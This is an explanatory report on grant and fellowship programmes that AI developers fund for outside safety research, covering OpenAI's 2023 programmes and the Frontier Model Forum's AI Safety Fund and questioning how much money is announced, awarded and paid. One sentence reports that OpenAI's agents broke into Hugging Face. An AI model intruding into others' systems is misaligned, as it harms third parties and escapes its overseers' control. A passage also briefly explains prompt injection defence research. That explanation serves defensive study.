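# Grants and Funds from AI Developers for Outside Safety Research

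## What these programmes are and how to judge them

Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies whose artificial intelligence (AI) models are among the most capable of their time, have offered money, fellowships and free use of their models to outside researchers for work on AI safety. These researchers do not work for the company supporting them and are typically at a university, a nonprofit or a small specialist firm. AI safety research studies how AI systems can do harm, through misuse or through behaviour nobody intended, and how to prevent it. The donors include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google and Microsoft.

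The companies often request proposals for alignment research, model evaluation and red-teaming. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend and remain under human oversight. Model evaluation measures what a model can do and how it behaves, usually by running it through a set of test tasks. In red-teaming, researchers attack a system, for instance by trying to get weapon-making instructions from it, to find its weak points before someone hostile does. Evaluators and red-teamers need access to the company's model, while someone working on the mathematics of alignment may not, and this affects how much a researcher depends on the donor.

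### What the White House asked for in 2023

The earliest of these programmes date from 2023. In July of that year, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary safety commitments to the US government. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists the commitments, two of which mention safety research.

Point 1 is mainly about red-teaming, but in it the companies also promised to advance ongoing research in AI safety, naming interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) and robustness against misuse. In point 7 they promised to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. More loosely, they also "commit generally to" several things in that point, including "advancing AI safety research".

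Point 1 of the document has the companies use independent experts for red-teaming, and point 2 mentions engaging with academia and civil society "as appropriate". Point 4 calls for bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, unless a company covers its AI systems in an existing bug bounty scheme. These rewards are the closest the document comes to funding outsiders. It sets no amount or deadline for research spending and does not require companies to fund anyone else's studies, so a company could keep its commitments while doing all of its safety research in-house.

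Eight more companies signed in September 2023. The White House summary issued then, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), has even less on research than the earlier one. It keeps the priority for societal risks but drops the sentence on safety research in general. Apple joined in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text of the commitments. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. One indicator is whether the company advances AI safety research, but none concerns research grants. The scores are based on what each company had published by the end of 2024, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not publish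 what it did. Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the promises. So the grant programmes can't be read as compliance with a specific pledge to the government. Under each programme, a company owes only what it said it would pay when it announced the programme.

### Why developers pay outsiders

One reason the companies give for these programmes is a shortage of people. In December 2023 OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme, announced in *Superalignment Fast Grants*. It required no prior experience in alignment, and OpenAI wrote that it was especially keen to bring newcomers into the field. In late 2026 Anthropic opened a paid research residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers, which does not require a background in machine learning. The residency is partly a means of recruitment, as Anthropic hopes that residents will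 carry on in AI research afterwards, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere".

The companies also say they want approaches other than their own. The fullest version of the argument is in OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which explains a $7.5 million contribution to a British fund. OpenAI holds that laboratories like itself are best placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. It adds that today's dominant methods may stop working as systems grow more capable, in which case the most valuable research would be work that never depended on them. This is a good argument, but an awkward one for donors. A company that wants variety should probably let someone else choose the projects, because the ones it finds most promising will tend to resemble its own thinking.

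Independent testing is another purpose of these grants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs a pooled fund, and its *AI Safety Fund* page lists standardised third-party evaluations of frontier models among the fund's purposes. The argument for such evaluations is that the public has little reason to trust a company's assessment of its own work. OpenAI made a similar argument in November 2026 when it gave four outside evaluators access to its internal systems. It was also under some pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and that OpenAI had since promised independent assessments under an accord with the White House.

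In much of this research, the donor is also the subject of study, which creates a conflict of interest. A researcher who tests a company's model with that company's money may find something that drives away customers or invites regulation, and the same researcher may want another grant next year. This can matter even if nobody asks for a favourable result. A funding effect is a statistical association between who pays for a study and what it concludes. An agenda effect is a donor's influence on which questions researchers take up, and it can occur even if every published result is honest. Funding effects are a serious concern for an evaluation of the donor's own product and a fairly weak one for a theorem in complexity theory, while agenda effects are a concern for both.

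### The forms that support takes

In the simplest arrangement, a company runs its own grant programme. It issues a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that states which research it will fund and on what terms, and then picks the winners. OpenAI ran its Superalignment Fast Grants this way, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as a funding partner. This arrangement gives the company the most control and lets it move fast. OpenAI promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the closing date.

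Several companies can instead pool their money. The AI Safety Fund, set up in October 2023 with more than $10 million, combines contributions from the Forum's four founding companies with gifts from philanthropic donors. A pooled fund needs an administrator to issue calls for proposals, organise review and pay the grants. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, first administered the AI Safety Fund. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, the Forum took over, so a body founded by the donor companies now runs the fund.

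In a third arrangement, a company puts money into a fund that a government runs. OpenAI's $7.5 million went to the Alignment Project, created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. OpenAI says that its grant does not influence the selection process. This is the donor's own account, but it is more believable than such assurances usually are because, by OpenAI's description, the institute already had a pool of expert-reviewed proposals and the money lets it fund more of them.

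Fellowships pay for a person's time. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) describes the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and provides a stipend, technical support and access to OpenAI's models. Some schemes of this type are only loosely "outside" the developer. Anthropic's residents may do excellent research, but it would be odd to call it independent, because they work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, each with an Anthropic mentor and preferably in the company's San Francisco offices. They are paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

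Finally, a company can give API credits, which are prepaid use of its models through an interface that lets a researcher's software send them requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, offers up to $50,000 in credits per grant for safety research on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The credits are for Tinker, the company's model-training service. Donors value credits at list price, though supplying them normally costs less. A researcher can't use them to pay an assistant or buy a competitor's services. So $50,000 in credits is a smaller gift than $50,000 in cash, but it may be nearly as useful to someone whose main expense is running models.

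Announcements often mix these forms. One example from outside safety research is a programme for mathematicians, to which Anthropic and OpenAI each committed $5 million in October 2026. The Simons Foundation, a private science funder, manages it and makes the awards. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* reproduces a statement in which Anthropic describes its $5 million as "funding, compute, and Claude access", without a breakdown, so readers can't tell how much of it is money.

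### Announced, awarded and disbursed sums

Suppose a company announces a $10 million fund for safety research. This is the announced sum, the amount a donor publicly says it will give before choosing any recipients. A year later the company awards twelve research teams $500,000 each, which makes the awarded sum $6 million. Each grant is paid in three equal instalments, and by the following spring every team has received two. The disbursed sum, the amount recipients have received, is then $4 million. All three figures are correct, and a news story could report any of them as the amount the company gives.

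The gaps can arise without anyone breaking a promise. Finding good projects takes months, and a fund may get fewer strong proposals than it hoped for and keep the remaining money for another round. The administrator's own costs may come out of the total. Universities negotiate contracts slowly. Donors often hold back later instalments until a team reports progress, and some teams lose a key person and never finish. Recipients of credits may not use them all. Other causes are less innocent. A company can change its strategy, dissolve the team that ran the programme, or let a scheme lapse once the publicity has passed. These cases look alike from the outside because companies seldom publish what they have paid.

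That is why a disbursed sum can't be worked out from an announced one. Even the wording of an award can leave it unclear which stage the money has reached. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, states that eleven recipients "have received more than $5 million". Read literally, this means the money has been disbursed, but the figure may equally be the total of the awards, with instalments still to come. The announcement gives no amounts for individual recipients that would settle the question.

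### Four questions for every programme

The same four questions apply to each programme, whatever its form.

1. **How much did the donor announce?** It matters whether the figure is cash or credits, whether it is a fixed amount or a ceiling, and whose money it is. The Alignment Project exceeds £27 million in total, for example, and OpenAI's share of that, about £5.6 million, is roughly a fifth. Crediting OpenAI with the whole fund would be a large error.

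2. **How much reached researchers?** The best evidence is a list of recipients with an amount and a payment date for each. A list of names with one total is weaker, and a statement that a programme "supports" researchers is close to worthless. Where only an award is on record, the honest figure is the awarded sum, with the payments unknown.

3. **Who chose the recipients?** It could be the company's staff, an administrator, a panel of outside reviewers or a public body. How the candidates came forward matters too. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, that round went to "solicited grantees", people whom the fund had approached. The December 2025 recipients came out of a competition with more than 100 proposals.

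4. **What could the donor control?** Choosing the winners is only one kind of control. A donor can also set the topics, decide which models a researcher may examine, or hold a say over publication. The AI Safety Fund's first announcement restricted funding to research on deployed models, which left out whatever the companies had not yet released. At the other end, OpenAI pledged $2 million in November 2026 for research on children and AI, and according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* the research teams keep control of their conclusions and of publishing negative findings.

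A developer's control over what evidence gets published is easy to miss. Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators that OpenAI let in, may publish its own conclusions about OpenAI's models. But *OpenAI залучить шістьох дослідників Apollo для оцінювання безпеки ШІ* (UA.News), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI can limit how much supporting evidence Apollo makes public. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data make it look bad, which is a real concession. An outsider would struggle to check whether it complies, though, because it may still withhold material on grounds of security or intellectual property. An arrangement is at arm's length only if the donor can't decide who gets funded, what they study or what they publish.

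### Money from foundations tied to developers

This report includes grants from charitable foundations with ties to a developer only for comparison, because they are funded differently. A company's grants come out of its operating budget and it can stop them at any time, whereas a charity has to spend its assets on its charitable mission. The main example is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit one of whose three programmes is "AI Resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks. The foundation is still financially tied to OpenAI, since most of its assets, about $167 billion at the end of 2025, are shares in the company.

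The scale of the OpenAI foundation's giving is another reason to count it separately. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. It then approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months of 2026, of which it had paid several hundred million by December. Most company programmes for outside safety research are worth around $10 million or less, so they would barely affect a total that included the foundation's grants.

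In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new fund. The fund is a wholly owned company, not a charity, so Anthropic would own the money until the fund gave it away. Anthropic suggests using the money for large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It lists safety research as work it does inside the company, so this fund, too, serves only as a comparison.

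## OpenAI's two million-dollar programmes of 2023: Democratic Inputs to AI and the Cybersecurity Grant Program

Two of OpenAI's earliest grant programmes opened in 2023, shortly before the White House commitments, with $1 million each. On 25 May OpenAI announced Democratic Inputs to AI, which funded experiments in letting the public decide how AI models should behave. The Cybersecurity Grant Program, whose terms are dated 1 June, was for people who defend computer systems against attack. Democratic Inputs to AI produced ten prototypes and was then replaced by work inside the company. The Cybersecurity Grant Program kept taking applications, and OpenAI has since pledged it free model use worth far more than the original $1 million.

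### Ten grants for democratic experiments

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each, and Reuters' *OpenAI offers $100,000 grants for ideas on AI governance* (2023) gives the total as $1 million. The money came from OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that controlled the company at the time, so it was formally foundation money. But company employees helped choose the recipients, and the experiments were about the kind of product the company makes, so it makes more sense to treat the programme as the developer's.

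OpenAI used "democratic process" to mean one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and then reach a decision by a transparent method, which could be anything from majority voting to a jury chosen by lot. Applicants needed no background in AI or social science. Each team had to address at least one question about how a model should behave, either from OpenAI's list or of its own making, such as whether an assistant should give medical or legal advice, whether it should offer emotional support, or how varied the people should be when someone asks an image generator for "a CEO".

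Every team had to test its process with at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October, and release its code under an open-source licence. OpenAI planned to notify the winners on 14 July, fourteen weeks before the report was due. With 500 participants, the grant came to $200 per participant, which also had to cover staff and software.

OpenAI listed eight factors for judging applications. Four concern the participants: whether a process includes people from varied backgrounds, gives unpopular opinions a hearing, has good moderation, and can cope with trolls and fake accounts. The other four are closer to engineering: ways to measure quality, a process that works online with large numbers of people, a procedure that is easy to understand and trust, and results that somebody can act on. In practice, the results were mostly for OpenAI to act on, since nobody else can change how ChatGPT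 behaves.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries for ten grants, according to its results post, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A joint committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked the winners. OpenAI wrote that far more than ten teams were qualified, and that the committee chose for variety. The winning teams had members from 12 countries and backgrounds that included law, journalism, peace-building and machine learning. With so many good applications, the final choice was largely a matter of judgement. Including outside experts was better than letting the company choose alone, but because its employees sat on the committee, the selection was not independent of the donor. The timetable was also tight, with only twenty days between the closing date and the date for notifying winners.

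OpenAI awarded $1 million through Democratic Inputs to AI, the same amount it had announced. It also wrote that it "funded 10 teams", and the teams delivered their prototypes, so they very probably received the money, though it would take a payment record to confirm this.

### How the projects worked

OpenAI put the teams' code in a public repository, *Democratic inputs*, with links to their reports. The projects had little in common beyond the brief. One team, Ubuntu-AI, built a platform that pays African creatives for contributing to machine learning about their own designs. Others worked on voting methods or video discussions.

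The Collective Dialogues team tried to write policies that people on opposite political sides could accept. US participants deliberated on an issue, such as how an assistant should handle information about vaccines. AI generated candidate policy clauses, experts sifted them, and the process ended in a vote. The team looked for proposals with strong support in every camp, not necessarily those with the most support overall. For example, if two camps are equally large, proposal A might have the support of 95% of one and 45% of the other, or 70% overall, while proposal B has 68% in both. A would rank first by overall support even though most of one camp doesn't support it, but B would rank first if proposals were judged by their lowest support in any camp.

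Every guideline from the process with US participants, including the one on vaccines, had over 72% support across Democrats, Independents and Republicans, which is a good result on such a divisive subject. A clause on regularly updating the policy as new issues arise and AI's capabilities develop averaged 85% support, though it is fairly easy to agree to.

In every session, the process failed a small group who felt strongly that it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. Majority voting gave them outcomes they strongly opposed. Seeking agreement between political parties does little for such a group if its members are spread across all the parties.

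The Inclusive.AI team, which wanted to involve underserved populations, tested a possible remedy by giving participants voting tokens to distribute over many statements, so that the result showed how strongly people felt as well as what they preferred. If 100 people have ten tokens each and ten of them put all their tokens on one statement, it gets 100. If the other ninety spread theirs evenly over ten different statements, each of those gets 90, and the ten people's choice wins. This is welcome if the ten are the people whom a rule would hurt, but much less so if they are an organised lobby. The team found that people saw voting methods as more democratic and fair when the methods showed strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say. This is evidence about what people will accept as legitimate, but not about whether the resulting rules are good.

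Democratic Fine-Tuning collected values instead of votes. Its chatbot presented participants with scenarios and produced "value cards" that they could review and evaluate. The name refers to fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts how an existing model behaves. In principle, a value can guide a model in cases that nobody voted on, though somebody still has to decide what the value implies in each case. The Case Law team began by holding workshops in which experts discussed specific scenarios. It recorded their opinions as a set of considerations for each scenario, somewhat as courts build up precedents.

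A team called Generative Social Choice devised a method for selecting a few positions that reflect a group's range of opinion while finding some common ground. Guarantees in the mathematics of representation are typically proportional, so if a method selects five statements, any like-minded fifth of the participants should find one that represents their view. This avoids forcing a divided group into a single answer, but the developer must still turn the five answers into one behaviour for the model.

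OpenAI reported that most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to the internet and digital tools. Some teams also found that the participants they recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic participants were more supportive of AI models' behaviour in general. This bias is awkward in a programme that an AI company funds, because it makes the public look happier with the company's products than it probably is.

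Rappler, a Philippine news organisation and one of the ten grantees, held focus groups online and in person. It had trouble transcribing what participants said in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, because ready-made speech recognition tools, including OpenAI's Whisper, work less well in these languages than in English.

Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. This is a problem for training models on public opinion, because a model will keep reflecting old opinions until someone retrains it. OpenAI concluded that a process should dig deep enough to find people's more stable values, and be sensitive enough, or run often enough, to catch real changes. Two teams, Collective Dialogues and Deliberation at Scale, also reported that taking part in a session made people more likely to think that the public could help guide AI, though participants could not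 yet know whether OpenAI would use anything they had said.

### What OpenAI did with the results

OpenAI originally planned to run A/B tests, and said in its launch post that it had limited the grants to questions about model behaviour to make this possible. In an A/B test, some users get one version of a product, others get another, and the company compares the two. Here the second version would have been a model changed according to a team's recommendations. A published test would have been the clearest evidence that a grant had an effect.

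OpenAI was still at the planning stage in January 2024, when it announced a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers to build a system for collecting public input on model behaviour and encoding it into OpenAI's models. It also promised to keep working with the grant teams and to run pilots that used their prototypes to steer models.

The later work centred on the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. The first version dates from May 2024. In February 2025, more than a year after the grant programme's results, OpenAI published a major update in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) and attributed it partly to outside feedback. OpenAI wrote that it had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and that it wanted to consider much broader public input "in the future".

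A more concrete result came that August. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec. It found that respondents largely agreed with the document, and it adopted some changes where they did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a second-hand summary, puts the agreement at 80% and mentions a change to the guidelines on political content. Another summary, by Longterm Wiki, says OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals and adopted some, deferred some, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI also released the data, which at least lets outsiders compare what people asked for with the changes OpenAI made.

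A change to the Model Spec should eventually reach the models. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI describes the document as a shared framework for training and evaluation, and says that it is investing in public feedback such as collective alignment. The 2025 survey could therefore plausibly affect how a model behaves. It is much less clear whether the 2023 grants did. OpenAI's follow-up work shares the programme's purpose and probably some of its lessons, but there is no good public evidence that any of the ten prototypes changed a model. Proving that one did would require identifying a specific rule from a specific team and comparing the model before and after, which is roughly the A/B test that OpenAI originally had in mind.

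### Consultation without power

OpenAI's launch post lists "participation washing" among the things that undermine democratic processes. The term means inviting people to take part so that a decision looks legitimate, when someone else has already made it or will make it regardless. Democratic Inputs is open to the same objection, because OpenAI drew up the list of questions, had employees on the selection committee, and kept every decision about its models for itself. The scope was also narrow. Participants could discuss how a model should talk about politicians, but the grants did not cover AI's economic impact or who should share in its benefits. OpenAI acknowledged these limits.

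OpenAI had also replied to the objection before anyone applied. It said the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding", and that the answers mattered less than better methods for reaching them. It hoped the new tools could inform decisions more directly later. It described the programme as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute, and wrote that the most powerful systems must have strong public oversight.

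This reply is convincing for the ten grants themselves. The teams struggled to recruit a representative public, and the opinions they collected could change within a day, so making the results binding would have been reckless. But "at least for now" implies that the public will later have more of a say, and the objection has grown stronger with time. In the 2025 survey, after two more years of experience, OpenAI still decided by itself which public proposals to accept. That was not a democratic process by OpenAI's own 2023 definition, in which the participants decide on an outcome. OpenAI could give the public some power while keeping some control, for instance by promising in advance to adopt any change with a certain level of support unless it publishes its reasons for refusing.

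### A fund for defenders

The Cybersecurity Grant Program was also a $1 million programme, but its grants were not necessarily in cash. OpenAI took applications on a rolling basis and offered support in increments of $10,000, as API credits, direct funding "and/or equivalents".

OpenAI argued that defenders in computer security have an advantage because they can coordinate, and that AI could help them use it. It was responding to an old saying in the field that defenders have to be right every time and attackers only once. It wanted to get new capabilities to defenders first and to develop ways to measure how good AI models are at cybersecurity. Most of the projects it suggested were practical, such as automatically patching software flaws, detecting attempts to trick people into giving away access, and setting up "honeypots", decoy systems that lure attackers in. It strongly preferred practical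 defensive work and ruled out offensive projects.

The Cybersecurity Grant Program was less independent of its donor than Democratic Inputs. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) give the company sole discretion to accept or reject proposals and don't mention outside reviewers. Recipients can spend a grant only on the approved project and can't sell credits or exchange them for cash. But applicants keep the intellectual property in their proposals, and the terms give OpenAI no right to approve publications. OpenAI favours projects with a clear plan for sharing their work.

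One clause that could still worry researchers allows OpenAI to end the arrangement if it decides that someone's participation exposes it, or anyone else, to a risk of liability or harm. This is probably standard legal caution, but security researchers look for flaws, and a flaw in one of OpenAI's own products could arguably count as such a risk.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* also requires applicants to acknowledge that OpenAI may develop or fund projects similar or identical to theirs. A company that has read thousands of proposals needs some protection against claims that it stole an idea, but a small security firm still has to send a detailed plan to a company that might build the same thing.

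### From research grants to free model use

After a year, the Cybersecurity Grant Program had received over 600 applications. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes eight of the funded projects but does not list the grant amounts. Two of the projects count as AI safety research because they deal with the security of AI models themselves. David Wagner's group at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Adam Breuer's laboratory at Dartmouth studied how to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data by interacting with it.

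Most of the other projects use AI as a tool for ordinary computer security. The company Coguard used it to find badly configured software, and a team at Boston University tried to make language models better at detecting and fixing flaws in code. Another grantee, Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, trained investigators of atrocity crimes, among others. This work reduces harm, and some of it guards against misuse of AI, but it does little to show whether AI models are safe.

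A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows how hard it is to exclude offensive work. The researchers studied how to automate red-teaming and tested AI agents in capture-the-flag challenges, in which players look for weaknesses in a controlled environment. Finding a weakness takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the same point with the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code.

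The best figures for the programme as a whole are in OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025), which reports that the company had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 research initiatives, fewer than 3% of the total. If the fund was still $1 million, the average award was at most about $36,000, including API credits. OpenAI also added priorities such as the privacy of training data and the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It introduced microgrants too, which are small awards for quick experiments, paid entirely in API credits.

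In February 2026 OpenAI committed a further $10 million, again in credits. It sought teams with a proven record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure, which would exclude most newcomers. It announced the money alongside Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that gives vetted users fuller use of its models for security work. OpenAI's models refuse some requests, and automated monitors watch for suspicious activity, so legitimate researchers can run into restrictions meant for criminals. Credits are worth less to those researchers if OpenAI doesn't grant them fuller access.

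The first four recipients were the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names them but gives no amounts. The same announcement has a much longer list of banks and technology firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, that had signed up to support Trusted Access, but it doesn't present them as grant recipients.

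OpenAI made a far larger commitment in September 2026, when its president, Greg Brockman, announced $1 billion at a summit for 300 security leaders, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). The commitment is for water and electricity providers, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and others with few resources for security. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI describes it as subsidised access to Daybreak, its cyber-defence service, along with training, technical support and partnerships. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* calls it credit against OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI's product page, *Daybreak*, likewise advertises "$1 billion in Daybreak credits".

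OpenAI wants defenders to use up the billion within six months, by early March 2027. "Subsidised" needn't mean free, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement whether a half-price subscription would count towards the total at its full price or only for the discount. The subsidy is help for people who run essential services. It is separate from the grant programme, and none of it should be counted as funding for safety research.

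| Date | Announced sum | Form | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $1 million | Cash, API credits or equivalents, in unstated proportions | 28 research initiatives by March 2025 |
| March 2025 | No total given | Microgrants in API credits | No recipients named in the announcement |
| February 2026 | $10 million | API credits | Four companies named in April 2026, without amounts |
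| September 2026 | $1 billion, outside the grant programme | Subsidised access, training and support | Intended for use within six months |

The programme looks much smaller without the credits. OpenAI's announcements account for at most the original $1 million in cash, and the true figure may be well below that because credits counted towards that sum from the beginning.

### Why only one of them grew

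OpenAI had a say in choosing the recipients of both programmes. Through Democratic Inputs, it asked outsiders how a model should behave, whereas the Cybersecurity Grant Program was for outsiders doing useful things with the product. Taking the answers from Democratic Inputs seriously would have meant giving up some control over the product, so OpenAI unsurprisingly found the cybersecurity programme easier to expand. Credits are also cheaper to give than cash, and a security team that builds its tools around OpenAI's models may well become a paying customer.

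Sales do not explain all of this. By 2026, models from OpenAI and other companies had become much better at finding flaws in software, so defenders needed help more urgently than in 2023. After attacks on US water systems, and before the billion-dollar pledge, OpenAI offered states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. OpenAI reported that teams used this support to develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running. There was no comparable emergency over how ChatGPT should discuss public figures.

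The form of payment also affects how much recipients depend on the donor afterwards. A Democratic Inputs team received a fixed grant, published its code and report, and could then end its dealings with OpenAI. A security team with API credits can publish too, but if its tools run on OpenAI's models, it will need more credits, or money to buy them, when the first ones run out.

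## The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

OpenAI ran both of its 2023 programmes itself. The AI Safety Fund, which started in October 2023, was at first more independent of its donors because the Meridian Institute managed the grants. Meridian closed in 2025, and the donor companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over. Researchers have won more than $9 million from the fund since it started.

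### Four companies and four philanthropic donors

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Forum in 2023 as a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Member firms fund it through fees. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it concentrates on serious risks to public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and does not lobby. Amazon and Meta joined later and were on the Forum's *Membership* page by June 2025, but neither is among the fund's listed donors.

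The Forum announced the fund on 25 October 2023, in the same statement that introduced its first executive director, Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The statement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, gives the initial funding as "over $10 million". Besides the four founding companies, the donors were Eric Schmidt, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and two charities, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

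When the fund was announced, the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed any money, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), which reproduces the statement. The Forum has continued to list the foundation as a supporter, so it probably did pay.

The donors wanted the fund to concentrate on new ways of evaluating and red-teaming models for dangerous capabilities. They argued that academic safety research had to catch up with industry's rapid progress in AI. The Forum also called the fund an important part of keeping a promise its members had made to the White House to help third parties discover and report vulnerabilities in AI systems. A grant can pay someone to look for flaws, but it doesn't help with reporting them, because the company still has to accept the report and act on it.

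The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy founded in 1997, worked on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health. It ran the fund through its Meridian Prime arm. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), Meridian wrote that it would work in partnership with the Forum and draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies. An advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies, and people with experience in grant-making was to support it. The companies therefore had some influence from the beginning, even though an outsider ran the fund. It is hard to say how much, because Meridian didn't specify in the statement whether the committee would advise on individual proposals or only on general priorities.

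### How much the fund has awarded

The Frontier Model Forum gives the fullest figures in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, where it calls the fund a $12 million initiative. The increase from "over $10 million" may come from later gifts, which the companies said at the launch they expected, or $12 million may be a more exact figure.

In the first round, the fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. In the second, it awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $473,000. Its 23 grants total slightly over $9.2 million and average about $400,000.

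In *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, which opens the same report, Meserole writes that the Forum has "allocated more than $10m" through its partnership with the fund. That is about $800,000 more than the $9.2 million awarded in the two rounds. "Allocated" could include running costs or money set aside for projects the Forum has yet to choose, or Meserole may have been using the fund's familiar headline figure. Either way, the letter's figure is higher than the amount awarded.

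If the fund had $12 million, at most $2.8 million is left. The remainder is probably smaller, because two years of administration also cost money. If administration took a tenth of the fund, about $1.6 million would remain. Meserole's figure, read literally, leaves less than $2 million unallocated. At the average size of a second-round grant, $2.8 million would pay for five more projects and $2 million for four.

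The Forum names the fund's eight donors but publishes only their combined total, not how much each gave. If the four companies had supplied the entire $12 million, they would have given an average of $3 million each. Philanthropic donors supplied part of it, so the companies' average must be lower. It could be much lower, and one company may have given several times as much as another. It is therefore unclear whether companies or philanthropic donors supplied most of the money, and how much of the $9.2 million to credit to the developers.

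The Forum's accounts give little information about the fund. Siviq, a website that profiles US nonprofits using their tax filings, lists the Forum's 2024 spending as about $1.0 million, far less than the $4 million of the first round. Presumably Meridian held the fund's money at that stage. For the 2025 financial year, the Forum reports operating revenue of $3 million, also less than the cost of the second round. It breaks down its expenses by percentage but doesn't report the fund's contributions, costs and payments separately.

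In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that the second-round teams "have received" more than $5 million. According to the annual report, the Forum awarded these grants in November, only weeks earlier. The figure is therefore more likely to be the amount awarded than the amount paid out, since few funders pay for a year of research up front.

### Invitations first, then an open call

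The companies said at the launch that the fund would issue its first call for proposals within a few months. In April 2024, the fund instead offered grants by invitation. Meridian approached researchers working on new methods for evaluating frontier models, and the fund promised to name the recipients in July. The first open calls came in November 2024, nearly thirteen months after the launch.

Starting with invitations was defensible. In early 2024 few teams could build a serious test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons, and an administrator with good advisers could find them faster by calling around than by running a competition. But researchers whom nobody on the committee knew had no chance, and outsiders can't compare the grantees with rejected applicants, because no one was formally rejected.

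The AI Safety Fund published its open calls with deadlines, budgets and criteria. Its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity and *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity opened on the same day, and an *RFP* (2024) on AI agents followed a month later.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2024 | Cybersecurity and biosecurity calls open |
| 16 December 2024 | Call on AI agents opens |
| 20 January 2025 | Cybersecurity and biosecurity proposals due |
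| 31 January 2025 | Proposals on AI agents due |
| 12 May 2025 | Meridian announces that it will close |
| November 2025 | The Forum awards the grants |
| 11 December 2025 | The Forum names the recipients |

The process took 388 days from the first call to the announcement. Applicants had about two months to write a cybersecurity or biosecurity proposal and then waited more than nine months for an award. The administrator's collapse explains some of the delay, but applicants had already waited more than three months when Meridian announced its closure. Such a long wait hurts this kind of research because a team that planned in January 2025 to test the best models available would have found newer ones on the market by the time it received the money.

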